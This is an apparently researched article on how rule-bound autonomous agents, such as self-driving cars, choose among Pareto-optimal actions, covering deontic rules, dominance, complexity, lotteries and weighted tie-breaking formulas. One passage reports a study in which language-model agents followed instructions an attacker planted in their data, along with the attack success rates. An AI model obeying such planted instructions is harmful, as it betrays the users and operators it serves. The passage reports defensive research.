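# Choosing among several Pareto-optimal actions: tie-breaking, preference elicitation and human oversight for rule-constrained agents

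## How a rule-bound agent ends up with several undominated options

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, power station controllers and language-model systems that install software for a company. Designers usually give such an agent rules, which define what it may, must and must not do, and objectives, which measure how good a course of action is. A self-driving car has traffic rules to obey, and its objectives include keeping a safe distance from other vehicles and arriving soon.

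Rules and objectives together often don't single out one action. Several actions may satisfy every rule, and one of these may be the safest while another is the fastest. An option is *Pareto-optimal* when no permitted alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An agent can have many Pareto-optimal options, and people who work on the problem disagree about how it should choose among them and whether it should be the one to choose.

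Deb, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Declarative Logic-based Pareto-Optimal Agent Decision Making*, formalize the problem for agents that follow written rules. To their knowledge, nobody had combined a logic of rules with Pareto optimality. Their example is a red car on a highway, and what the car may do in its first second of driving illustrates most of how the method works.

### Permission, prohibition and obligation

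Deontic logic studies what follows from statements about duties and permissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, *Deontic Logic* (2006), sets out a traditional scheme with medieval roots that defines the other categories in terms of obligation. An act is permissible when there is no obligation to refrain from it, and forbidden when there is one. It is optional when neither doing it nor refraining from it is obligatory. If obligations never conflict, every act is either obligatory, optional or forbidden, and never more than one. A rule-bound agent therefore has a choice only about the optional acts.

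*Heterogeneous Active Agents, I* (Eiter, Subrahmanian and Pick, 1999) develops the theory behind IMPACT, a platform for building software agents on top of existing programs and databases. Each IMPACT agent has an *agent program*, a finite list of rules. A rule gives an action a status when a condition holds in the agent's current situation, or when other actions have certain statuses. The statuses are permitted, forbidden, obligatory, waived (the agent need not meet an obligation it would otherwise have) and "do", which marks the actions the agent carries out. Deb and colleagues keep all but "waived".

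The technical-report version, Eiter, Subrahmanian and Pick's *Heterogeneous Active Agents*, has an example from a tax office. The agent compares the income a person declares with the income that employers report for that person. If the declared income is below 70 per cent of the reported income, the agent must audit the person. Between 70 and 80 per cent it may, and above 80 per cent it must not. John Smith declares 50,000 against a reported 81,000, about 62 per cent, so the agent has to audit him. Denis Rumble declares slightly more than his employer reports, so the agent must not audit him. Jane Shady declares 78,000 against 100,000, or 78 per cent, so the agent may audit her but does not have to. Although the rules contain no mistake, one acceptable course of action includes her audit, another leaves it out, and no rule favours either.

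Rule languages of this family are still in use. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots with the same operators, and adds rules that allow exceptions and an ordering for resolving conflicts between rules. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) apply permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations (releases from an obligation) to agents driven by large language models. Their prototype intercepts each action before the agent takes it and checks it against the policy outside the model. For instance, an agent may install software on a managed machine but must notify the chief information security officer. The check covers only the action being attempted, so if ten different actions would pass, the language model still chooses which to attempt.

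### When a set of actions is feasible

An agent can do several things at once, such as change lane and accelerate, so the rules have to apply to combinations of actions. Deb and colleagues work with a *status set*, which is a list that assigns statuses to actions. A list that meets eight conditions is a *feasible status set*.

Their highway is a grid with three lanes and an exit lane. The red car starts in the first cell of the leftmost lane and moves at two cells per second. A green car is one cell ahead in the middle lane and an orange car is one cell ahead in the right lane, both moving at one cell per second. The red car's program keeps its speed between one and three cells per second, lets it change lane wherever a lane exists, and lets it leave at either of two exits. It also obliges the car to refuse any request to move left from another car on course for the cell the red car will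 occupy next, which Deb and colleagues call selfish behaviour. The eight conditions are these:

1. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted. If the red car must refuse a request, then refusing is among the things it may do.
2. The agent does whatever is obligatory. A list that contains the duty to refuse and omits the refusal fails.
3. The agent does only what is permitted. To hold its speed, the car needs an entry that permits holding its speed.
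4. No action is both permitted and forbidden. The car may accelerate to three cells per second and may not accelerate to four; no single acceleration has both statuses.
5. Every permitted action is possible in the current situation. A car moving at two cells per second cannot have permission to accelerate from one.
6. The list includes everything the rules imply. The red car is in the leftmost lane, so the list must contain the prohibition on going left.
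7. The actions done together respect the constraints on combinations. A car cannot turn left and right at once, or speed up and slow down at once.
8. If the situation is a valid one now, it remains valid after the actions. Two cars in one cell would be a collision, so no feasible status set leads there.

Deb and colleagues show that a list in which the red car holds its speed passes all eight tests. The car may also speed up or slow down, and either choice would leave it alone in its lane as long as the green car stays where it is. That already makes three feasible courses of action. The red car is also permitted to move right, since there is a lane on that side, but at two cells per second it would land in the cell that the green car reaches by holding its speed, so permission for an action does not guarantee that any feasible set contains it.

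Taken literally, conditions 5 and 6 conflict in this example. The program permits acceleration to any speed from one to three, whatever the starting speed. Condition 6 therefore requires the list to include a permission to accelerate from one to two, but condition 5 disallows it because the car is already moving at two, so there is no feasible status set. The original definition in Eiter and colleagues avoids this because a rule that permits, requires or triggers an action takes effect only if the agent can currently execute that action. The red car example makes sense only with the same restriction.

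Condition 2 is stronger than what deontic logic generally assumes. Standard systems allow for the fact that people violate obligations, but condition 2 excludes from the start any course of action that leaves an obligation unmet.

An agent also has more feasible options if it may take actions that the rules do not mention. Suppose a car's program has no rule about sounding the horn. The eight conditions do not require a rule to support each entry; Eiter and colleagues require only that the entries be compatible with the rules. A feasible status set can therefore include both a permission to sound the horn and the sounding of it. Joshi and colleagues set the opposite default, so the agent may do only what the policy expressly permits. Other languages leave this to the policy writer. According to *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), "not permitted" is not equivalent to "obliged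 not to" in the policy language AOPL, although a policy writer can add rules that make it so.

Two feasible status sets can contain the same actions to carry out and differ only in the permissions they list. Only the actions matter in deciding what the agent should do. A *feasible action set* is a set of actions that the agent may carry out together without breaking any rule or constraint.

### Objectives and dominance

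Early versions of the framework used a single number to choose among feasible status sets. Eiter and colleagues give the example of a factory that needs parts from one of two suppliers, whose prices, transport costs and delivery dates differ. They propose a cost function that combines the cost of the actions with the desirability of the resulting state, and the agent picks a set with the lowest cost. Stroe, Subrahmanian and Dasgupta (2005), in *Optimal status sets of heterogeneous agent programs*, likewise have the agent act on the feasible status set that optimises one objective function, and they add methods for finding that set or a near-optimal one. Barring exact ties, this approach selects one set, but somebody has to decide beforehand how many euros a day's delay is worth, and that decision is hidden in the formula.

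Deb and colleagues keep the considerations apart. An *objective* is a function that assigns a number to each feasible set, and higher is better. Their own example counts the lane changes in a set and puts a minus sign in front, so that fewer changes score higher. Given objectives f₁, …, fₘ, a feasible set S *dominates* a feasible set T when

fᵢ(S) ≥ fᵢ(T) for every i, and fⱼ(S) > fⱼ(T) for at least one j.

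A feasible set is Pareto-optimal when no other feasible set dominates it, and the *Pareto front* contains all the Pareto-optimal sets. The definition compares sets on each objective separately, so it never weighs safety against time. The front therefore stays the same if the designer measures time in hours instead of seconds, or replaces a score with its square root, as long as better sets keep higher scores.

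Suppose a car is in the middle lane with an exit coming up on the right, and its objectives are to change lanes as little as possible and to get close to the exit. Staying in lane avoids a lane change, while moving right gets the car closer to the exit, so neither option dominates the other. Both dominate moving left, which takes the car further from the exit and requires one lane change, the same number as moving right and one more than staying in lane.

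Deb and colleagues note that there may be no Pareto-optimal feasible status set, one, or many. There is none when the rules conflict, since a program that both permits and forbids the same executable action has no feasible status set. If there are finitely many feasible sets and at least one exists, then at least one is Pareto-optimal. This is because we can start from any feasible set and keep moving to one that dominates it. Each move improves some score and worsens none, so the process cannot loop and must end at a set that nothing dominates. There is exactly one Pareto-optimal set when only one feasible set exists, or when one set does at least as well as every rival on all objectives and strictly better on some. Otherwise there are several, either because options have identical scores or, more often, because options that do better on one objective do worse on another.

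The expected number of undominated options depends heavily on the number of objectives. With one objective and no ties, there is a single best option. With two objectives and independent random scores, if n options are ranked from best to worst on the first objective, the option in place k is undominated exactly when it beats all k − 1 options ranked above it on the second. This happens with probability 1/k, so the expected number of undominated options is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about five out of a hundred.

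Adding objectives quickly increases the number of Pareto-optimal options. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026), a mathematical study of points scattered at random in a cube, helps explain why. One point dominates another only if it is at least as good in every dimension, so each added dimension is another way for dominance to fail. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) measured the effect on a family of artificial optimisation problems. Fewer than 5 per cent of all solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99 per cent with twenty. These percentages do not carry over directly to a working agent because real objectives often overlap, as when a car brakes gently and improves both comfort and safety. But the Pareto test still eliminates fewer options as a designer adds separate concerns, and for an agent with twenty conflicting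 goals, it may leave nearly every option the rules allow.

### A delivery car with five options

In an example with invented numbers, a delivery car has five possible sets of actions. Each has a score for safety margin and a score for time saved, and higher is better on both.

| Option | Safety margin | Time saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | Pareto-optimal |
| B | 5 | 5 | Pareto-optimal |
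| C | 2 | 9 | Pareto-optimal |
| D | 4 | 4 | B dominates it |
| E | 8 | 8 | breaks a rule |

Eliminating E, which is not feasible, and then D, which is worse than B on both objectives, leaves A, B and C. Moving from A to B, the car gives up four points of safety margin to gain three points of time. Moving from B to C, it gives up three points of safety margin to gain four points of time. The two objectives do not determine whether either exchange is worthwhile.

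Without the rule, E would dominate both B and D, and the front would consist of A, E and C. B is undominated only because the rule excludes E. A ban can therefore shorten the list of options and also make a middling option undominated, by removing the one that dominated it.

This result depends on applying the rules as a filter before any scoring. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let the person in control of the agent rank compliance against other things. In their example, an agent has to cross a building. One route takes four steps, all expressly authorised. Another takes two, including at least one that the policy does not cover. An agent set to put compliance first takes the first route, and one set to put speed first, as in a rescue, takes the second. Other settings allow plans with forbidden steps. If the delivery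 car's designer similarly made rule-following a third objective, E would return to the front alongside A, B and C, because no other option matches its combination of safety and speed. Under Deb and colleagues' definition, however, no amount of saved time can make up for breaking a rule.

The delivery car's rules have removed E and its objectives have removed D. The car must still do A, B or C, and its designers gave it no other basis for choosing. Deb and colleagues describe the members of a Pareto front as equally good, which is a stronger claim than the definition of dominance makes. They also list several ways to pick one, including a random draw and a weighted total of the scores.

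There are four competing views on how to choose among A, B and C. The first is that any of the three will do, so the car may take whichever it finds first or draw lots. The second is that the designers should settle the matter beforehand with a secondary criterion, such as weights for safety and time. The third is that the car should find out how its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, would trade one objective against the other. The fourth is that the car should hand the choice to a human.

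## The view that any undominated option will do

The first reason to let the delivery car take any of A, B and C is that its objectives rank none of them above another. If the car chooses by a further standard of its own, it acts on a preference nobody gave it. A random draw adds no such preference. It also takes almost no time once the options are known, which is why Deb and colleagues suggest it for agents that must act nearly in real time. And when the options benefit different people, a draw favours none of them.

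### Picking and choosing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser wrote the standard philosophical treatment of taking something without a reason to prefer it, "Picking and Choosing" (1977). They say a person *chooses* when they take an option because they prefer it, and *picks* when their preferences are symmetrical. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, adds that picking is easier than choosing and that government officials are sometimes right to pick.

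In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of apparently identical sweets. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. People faced with the bowl do take a sweet, although Leibniz held that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice needs a reason. Ullmann-Margalit also warns against assuming that picking is always trivial, because the symmetry of the preferences defines it, however much is at stake.

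The delivery car's options are less alike than the sweets. A is much safer than C, and the principal may not regard them as exactly equal. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026) separates indifference, where a person can simply pick, from hard choices, where the options are neither ranked nor equal. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning is more permissive and thinks people can and must simply pick both when their reasons are equal and when the options are incommensurable. His example is asking a stranger for the time in a crowded street. You might ask the person whose shirt you like best, but the shirt only triggers your pick and is no reason to think that person knows the time.

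The philosopher Ruth Chang objects to picking arbitrarily when the decision is important. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, retell her example of someone who could become a trapeze artist or a philosopher and has run out of reasons either way. Chang thinks it would be a mistake to decide by tossing a coin. If she is right, picking arbitrarily is safer for a car choosing between two equally clear lanes than for one choosing how close to pass a cyclist.

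There is also an argument from expected value. *Why Be Random?* describes a familiar position in Bayesian decision theory, on which randomizing is rationally permissible only when the options look equally attractive. The reason is simple arithmetic. If the three options are worth v₁, v₂ and v₃ to the principal, an even draw is worth

(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) / 3,

which never exceeds the largest of the three and equals it only when all three are the same. If the car's owner would in fact prefer A, an even draw misses it two times in three. A defender of the draw therefore has to say that the owner has no such preference, or that the car has no time to find it out.

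*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) distinguishes four ways to decide when the known reasons do not single out an option: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. The view that any undominated option will do covers both picking, as when a car takes the first acceptable option on its list, and randomizing, as when it numbers the options and draws a number. The difference matters most when someone could lose out from the choice.

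### Whether fairness calls for a lottery

Suppose two permitted routes score the same on safety and time and differ only in which of two customers gets a parcel first. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, reports wide agreement that a lottery suits such a case only if the good is indivisible and too scarce for everyone with a claim to it. Several writers add that the claims must be exactly equal. Two customers who placed the same order at the same moment meet these conditions.

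Spiekermann lists three things a lottery can do. It keeps bad reasons out of the decision, because nobody can predict or steer a properly run draw. It signals that the allocator takes both claims seriously. More controversially, it gives each person a chance, which is itself something of value. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, defends the last idea and treats an equal chance as a stand-in for an equal claim. He wrote after Brighton and Hove, in England, had caused considerable public outcry by using a lottery to allocate school places.

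Henning doubts that anyone is owed a lottery. In his example a rescuer can save only one of two people. One of them learns that the rescuer will either hold a fair draw or save whoever's name is already on a piece of paper. If she has no idea whose name it is, she has a one-in-two prospect of survival either way. Henning concludes that it would be double counting to treat the chance in the draw as a benefit on top of that prospect. He also points out that other procedures keep bad motives out as well as a lottery does. The rescuer could pick a random date and save the person whose birthday comes next after it. The two people's chances would usually be unequal, but no prejudice could influence the result.

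This argument supports the first view more than the argument for lotteries does, since it would let the car take whichever route it finds first. Spiekermann replies that a lottery guarantees impartiality, whereas partial motives can always influence an arbitrary decision. He also thinks it should be possible to tell the loser truthfully that they could easily have won. He imagines an official who settles a dispute between two 50-year-olds by looking up the lottery numbers that decided where they went to university. The numbers were random, but with a different number the loser would have studied in another city and lived another life, so "you could easily have won" would be little comfort. Part of this complaint also applies to a car that relies on a random number stored at the factory. The number did not shape the customer's life, but the customer's hope of winning was empty from the start.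 Drawing the number when the conflict arises avoids this problem.

The equal-claims condition is harder to meet for A and C. A leaves other road users a wider safety margin, and C gets parcels to customers sooner. Someone the car might hit has a stronger claim than someone waiting for a parcel, so an even draw looks unfair to the person at risk. John Broome, whose view Spiekermann reports, would allow a lottery that gives each person a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. But a designer would then have to say how much stronger one claim is than the other, which the first view was supposed to make unnecessary.

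### How hard it is to find one option

A car has to find an undominated option before it can pick one. Deb and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given status set is Pareto-optimal is *co-NP-hard*. A yes-or-no problem is in the class co-NP when every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proof of a "no" is a feasible set that dominates the given one, which may be easy to check even when it is hard to find. A problem is co-NP-hard when a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in co-NP, and nobody knows a fast method for any co-NP-hard problem.

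The proof starts from a classic hard problem, which is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Deb and colleagues turn any such network into an agent:

1. For each point, the agent can apply a real colour (one of three) or a dummy colour.
2. The rules and constraints require it to colour every point.
3. It may not mix real and dummy colours, give one point two real colours, or give connected points the same real colour.
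4. Its only objective is the number of real colourings, and more is better.

Using dummy colours throughout is always feasible and scores zero. If the network has a proper three-colouring, using that instead scores one for every point and so dominates the dummy option. If it has none, no feasible set contains any real colour, and the dummy option is Pareto-optimal. A quick way to check whether the dummy option is Pareto-optimal would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether the network has a three-colouring.

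The agent in this proof has a single objective, so the difficulty comes from the rules and constraints, and cutting the number of objectives would not remove it. Settling for any one Pareto-optimal set does not help either. Anyone could tell from its score whether the colouring exists, so a fast way to find such a set would also solve the colouring problem.

These results concern the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier. Deb and colleagues' baseline method (Algorithm 2) first finds the entries that the rules force into every status set. It then goes through every larger list that might be feasible, stores the feasible ones, and returns one that no other dominates. With 20 actions that the agent can carry out or omit independently, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations before counting permissions and prohibitions.

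Their faster methods use the way an objective's score changes as a set grows. An objective is *anti-monotonic* if adding to a set never raises its score, as with the lane-change objective. For such objectives, Algorithm 3 checks whether the smallest possible list of entries is feasible, then tries every list with one more entry, then two more, and stops at the first level that contains a feasible set. Algorithm 4 does the same but counts only the actions to carry out. For objectives that reward additions, Algorithms 5 and 6 start with the largest sets and work down. They examine ten randomly chosen candidates at a time and may return an option that is not Pareto-optimal.

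Deb and colleagues tested the methods on simulated highways with 6 to 10 lanes plus an exit lane. Each highway had between 1 and 30 cars of each of three types, which differed in their permitted speeds. Three objectives penalized lane changes, missed exits and unsuitable speeds. All four methods beat the baseline in all 76 comparisons.

| Method | Direction of search | Average time saved against the baseline |
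|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 3 | up, one entry at a time | 94.8–96.2% |
| Algorithm 4 | up, one action at a time | 43.5–60.6% |
| Algorithm 5 | down, with random sampling | 48.9–59.8% |
| Algorithm 6 | down, with random sampling | 77.5–80.9% |

Algorithm 3 needed about a twentieth of the baseline's time. Deb and colleagues report times of 200 milliseconds to 1 second in several cases and a few seconds in some other important ones. Their cars decide once per second, so a computation that takes a few seconds finishes too late. They ran the tests on a machine with 36 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, and they want methods that run within milliseconds.

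### "Any" means the first one found

None of these methods draws at random from the Pareto front. The baseline's last instruction is to return a Pareto-optimal member of the stored list, without specifying which. A programmer would probably loop through the list and stop at the first undominated set. The car's choice would then depend on the order in which the programmer listed its actions.

Algorithm 3 has a more definite tendency, because it favors short lists. Suppose the rules already permit everything the delivery car needs for A, B and C, which take one, two and three actions respectively. If no smaller set is feasible, Algorithm 3 reaches A first and always returns it without checking B or C. If the numbers of actions were reversed, it would always return C, even though all the safety and time scores would be unchanged.

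An engineer could replace this behavior with a fair draw among A, B and C, but the draw needs the whole front, and Algorithm 3 is fast because it does not compute the whole front. Deb and colleagues list selecting from the front without computing all of it as future work. So no method yet offers both speed and impartiality, the two main attractions of the first view. Shuffling the candidates within each level would remove the effect of typing order but not the bias toward short lists.

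The speed of Algorithm 3 also gives designers a reason to change the objectives. Deb and colleagues suggest converting true objectives into similar anti-monotonic ones. This is harmless for lane changes but more worrying for an agent in a power station, where an extra alert to the engineers may make the plant safer. An objective that rewards the alert rises when the agent adds that action, so it is not anti-monotonic. A substitute that never rises when actions are added would leave out the alert's benefit.

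Deb and colleagues state that all three test objectives are anti-monotonic, but they describe one as penalizing a set that does not speed up when the exit is far away. Adding an acceleration to such a set would seem to remove the penalty and raise the score. The claim may still hold if the formula penalizes holding speed rather than the absence of acceleration, but they do not give the formula.

### A gap in the proof for Algorithm 3

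Deb and colleagues present Algorithm 3 as exact. They argue that smaller sets were not feasible, that the algorithm has compared the feasible sets on the current level with each other, and that bigger sets cannot do better because the objectives are anti-monotonic. The last step doesn't follow, because anti-monotonicity means only that a set cannot outscore its own subsets. A bigger set made up of different actions could still score higher.

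This counterexample is not from their paper. A car must deliver a parcel to a customer who is out. It can wait for the customer, which takes ten minutes (x), or leave the parcel with a neighbour (y). Under a constraint, whenever a neighbour has a parcel, the customer must have a message about it, and only a third action (z) sends that message. Actions y and z take one minute each. The only objective is the negative of the total minutes. Adding an action never lowers the total, so the objective is anti-monotonic.

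| Actions | Minutes | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no, the parcel is undelivered |
| x | 10 | yes |
| y | 1 | no, the customer has no message |
| z | 1 | no, the parcel is undelivered |
| y and z | 2 | yes |

The search first checks the empty set of actions, which is not feasible. It then checks single actions, finds that x is feasible, and stops and returns it. But y and z together take two minutes, while x takes ten, so they dominate x, and the algorithm has returned an option that is not Pareto-optimal. Algorithm 4 has the same flaw because it also stops at the first level with a feasible set.

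Their framework can express this case. A constraint cannot just require that the parcel be delivered, because the state before the car acts would violate it and condition 8 would no longer apply. Instead, as in the colouring proof, a rule can force a cost-free action that marks the parcel as due, and a constraint can require every due parcel to be delivered. If the rules also permit x, y and z, the starting list contains those permissions, and each further action adds one entry.

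The method can be repaired by making the search skip only the sets that contain a feasible set it has already found, and continue with the rest. It then finds every minimal feasible set, meaning one with no smaller feasible set inside it, and can return one that no other minimal set dominates. No other feasible set can dominate it either, because any set that did would contain a minimal set that scored at least as well and therefore dominated it too. But the repaired search can no longer stop at the first success, and it is unknown how much of the 95 per cent saving would remain. The experiments also don't show how often the original method goes wrong, because Deb and colleagues measured the quality of the answers only for Algorithms 5 and 6.

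### Unpredictability, replay and hidden bias

A car that chooses at random is harder for other drivers to anticipate. The cars in Deb and colleagues' highway example predict each other's positions by assuming that each will keep its current speed. A car that randomly selects a lane change or an acceleration makes that prediction wrong. Engineers and investigators also complain that they may be unable to reproduce a random decision after an accident.

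The second problem is easier to solve. Programs usually compute their "random" numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. If the car logs its seed, its software version and its options in order, an investigator can replay the draw. The log doesn't help the driver in the next lane, who needed to know the choice beforehand. An announcement is more useful to that driver, and the cars in the example can send one because their requests to change lane work like turn signals.

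The car should also fix and log its list of options before it obtains the seed, because someone who knows the seed first can work out which place on the list will win and arrange the list accordingly. Somebody also has to decide which number stands for which option. A second lottery could settle that, but it would need a list of its own, so at some point a person or program has to choose without a lottery.

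Declaring the lottery openly addresses much of the worry about bias from search order. Saunders argues that an artificial lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one when people suspect the natural one of bias, and the order in which a program happens to find its options is a natural lottery. Henning objects to a bias that follows race or sex, but sees nothing wrong with a rescuer who turns out to pick the person in the brightest shirt 99 times out of 100. By that standard, a car's preference for short action lists is harmless when it only decides between two clear lanes. It is more worrying if serving one neighbourhood takes an extra action, such as opening a gate, so the car always serves the other one first.

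Tie-breaking rules of this sort are common in existing systems. Swanepoel and Corks describe ensembles, in which several neural networks vote on an answer. Designers can avoid ties by using an odd number of networks if there are two possible answers, such as whether a tumour is benign or cancerous. Ties are harder to avoid when there are more answers, and how to break them becomes a significant design decision.

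A declared lottery still can't correct a mistake made before the draw. Henning notes that prejudice can distort the earlier judgement that two people have equal claims, so that a fair coin is then tossed between the wrong candidates. The delivery car's option D is excluded from the draw because B beats it on safety and time. If D were the quietest route and the designers had considered the residents' sleep, no other option would dominate D, and it would have had the same chance as the rest.

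## The view that designers should settle the choice in advance

When the delivery car takes the first undominated option it finds, it may choose between A and C based on their order in a list, even if nobody intended that. Before the car goes into service, designers can prevent this by writing a secondary criterion for choosing within the Pareto front.

There is a strong case for settling the choice in advance. A car with a fixed criterion makes the same choice whenever it faces the same options and scores, so a regulator can test it in thousands of simulated situations before it goes on sale. After a crash, an investigator can apply the criterion to the logged scores and check whether the car followed it. The car also doesn't have to wait for a person, which matters when it decides once per second. And if it passes too close to a cyclist because a formula gave safety a weight of 0.3, the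 people who chose that weight are accountable.

Most of these benefits depend on designers publishing the criterion in a form others can read. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, the computer scientist Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn complains that many robots blend safety, legality, efficiency and comfort into one score. An outsider then can't easily see why the robot acted as it did or whether its makers balanced the goals properly.

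### Four formulas

The simplest criterion is a *weighted sum*. The designers give each objective a weight, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. If safety has weight w and time has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- A: 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w
- B: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5
- C: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

With equal weights, A and C tie at 5.5 and B scores 5, so the designers still need a rule for ties. Lowering w only slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49, switches the car from A, its safest option, to C, its fastest.

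No weights select B. The totals for A and C always average 5.5, so the higher of the two is always at least 5.5, while B's total is always 5. On a graph of safety against time, B lies slightly below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can't select an option below such a line. If B scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie above the line and win for any w between 3/7 and 4/7.

In a 1997 paper on the drawbacks of weighted sums, Indraneel Das and John Dennis explained the geometry of this problem and why evenly spaced weights often produce options bunched together in a few parts of the front. With the delivery car, a designer who tried w = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would get C five times, a tie once and A five times, and might conclude that there was no middle option.

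It is debatable whether missing B is a fault. If a point of safety and a point of time are each worth a fixed amount, then A or C is worth more than B, whatever those amounts are. Even a coin toss between A and C gives an expected score of 5.5 on both objectives. But a principal may dislike very low scores more than a weighted sum allows for, and three other formulas account for that in different ways.

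Under *distance to the ideal point*, the car takes the option nearest to an imaginary one with the best available score on every objective, here 9 for safety and 9 for time. A falls short by 0 and 7, so its straight-line distance is √(0² + 7²) = 7. B falls short by 4 on both, so its distance is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. The result depends on how the designers measure distance. If they simply add the two shortfalls, B is 8 away while A and C are 7 away, the same ranking as an equally weighted sum gives.

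The *best worst score* rule, or maximin, picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The *product* rule multiplies each option's scores and picks the option with the highest product, so gains and losses count as ratios. Moving from A to B multiplies the time score by 2.5 and the safety score by about 0.56, so the product rises.

| Formula | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | A and C tie |
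| Distance to ideal point (lower is better) | 7 | 5.7 | 7 | B |
| Worst score | 2 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Product | 18 | 25 | 18 | B |

A weighted sum with positive weights lets the car search for one Pareto-optimal option without computing the rest of the front. The feasible option with the highest total is always Pareto-optimal, because any option that dominated it would have a higher total. The search may still be slow, since Deb and colleagues' hardness proof applies even to an agent with a single objective.

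### Units, zero points and extra options

Unlike the Pareto front, the results of these formulas can depend on the units or zero points of the scales. Suppose the designers add 10 to every score, with no change to the car or the road. The products become 19 × 12 = 228 for A, 15 × 15 = 225 for B and 12 × 19 = 228 for C, so B goes from first to last. If the designers instead measure time in units a tenth of the size, the scores for time become ten times larger and three of the four formulas give a different answer.

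| Formula | Original scores | 10 added to every score | Time scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A and C tie | A and C tie | C |
| Distance to ideal point | B | B | C |
| Worst score | B | B | A |
| Product | B | A and C tie | B |

The product rule therefore needs a meaningful zero point, such as the level at which the option is worthless. It also fails with negative scores, such as Deb and colleagues' score for lane changes. If a second objective also uses negative scores, an option scoring −3 on both beats one scoring −1 on both, because its product is 9 rather than 1.

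Designers who use a weighted sum can easily correct for a change of unit by dividing the weight on time by ten when they multiply the time scores by ten. But a published weight means little unless they also publish the unit. A reader who learns only that safety and time have equal weights can't predict what the car will do.

Another weakness of using distance to the ideal point is that adding an option the car doesn't choose can change which option it does choose. Suppose the car gains an option F with 0 for safety and 13 for time. The best available time score rises from 9 to 13, which moves the ideal point. The distances are now 11 for A, about 8.9 for B, about 8.1 for C and 9 for F, so the car switches from B to C. Designers can avoid this by fixing the ideal point in advance instead of calculating it from the available options.

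### A tie-break that punishes the worst shortfall

A recent method for training language-model agents combines a weighted sum with a concern for low scores. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, collect cases where an agent failed, for example by following instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. The same model proposes several corrected versions of what it did. Automatic checks score each version on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusals and valid use of tools. The method discards versions below set thresholds on the last three, then discards dominated ones, and scores the rest by

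r = Σ wₘzₘ − λ × max[wₘ(1 − zₘ)],

where zₘ is the score on objective m, from 0 to 1, and wₘ is its weight. The second term subtracts the largest weighted shortfall, and λ sets how much that shortfall counts.

The formula can select B. With the delivery car's scores divided by 10 and weighted equally, A and C each have a weighted sum of 0.55 and a largest shortfall of 0.4, while B has a weighted sum of 0.5 and a largest shortfall of 0.25. B therefore scores higher when 0.5 − 0.25λ exceeds 0.55 − 0.4λ, that is, when λ is above one third.

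Yin and colleagues use the score to choose training examples, not to make an agent's live decisions. They also tested the method without the Pareto step, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded in 54.0 per cent of tests with the full method and 58.6 per cent without Pareto selection, compared with 81.2 per cent before any training. The agent complied with 12.5 per cent of harmful requests with the full method and 20.3 per cent without Pareto selection. This is evidence for selecting from the Pareto front, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tie-break formula.

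Their further claim that the formula ranks only candidates that have survived the Pareto step is true when they build the set of examples to imitate, but not in the later reinforcement-learning stage. There, the same score is the reward for every new attempt the model makes, whether or not another attempt dominates it, so a criterion meant for breaking ties becomes the general objective.

### Ranking the objectives

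Designers who don't want to say how many points of time a point of safety is worth can rank the objectives instead. In a *lexicographic* order, the car compares options on the most important objective first and uses the next objective only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. The car takes A if safety ranks first and C if time does.

A ranking needs no common unit and is easy to explain. Wongpiromsarn, quoted by Iowa State University, argues that when safety truly comes first, no weight can express that priority, because with any weight, a large enough time saving can make up for some loss of safety.

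A strict ranking can be just as extreme, though. Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, so objectives below the top one hardly ever matter. A car that ranked safety first would give up all its time savings to raise its safety score from 9 to 9.01.

Designers usually settle such choices by setting a threshold. If they accept any safety score of at least 4, C fails, A and B pass, and the car takes B because it saves more time than A. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since the car would take A if it were 6 and C if it were 2.

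### Rulebooks

A complete ranking also requires the designers to compare every pair of objectives, including those they would prefer to leave unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a more flexible method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. In their system, a *rule* is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a standard, so lower numbers are better. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit. A rule against hitting people might measure the energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision at least slows down.

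A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between some of them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which it does better. One rule may rank above another, rank equally with it or be incomparable to it.

The delivery car can use a rulebook with one rule for safety and one for time, where each violation is the amount by which the score falls short of 9. A then has violations of 0 for safety and 7 for time, B has 4 and 4, and C has 7 and 0.

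| Relation between the two rules | What remains |
|---|---|
| Safety ranks above time | A |
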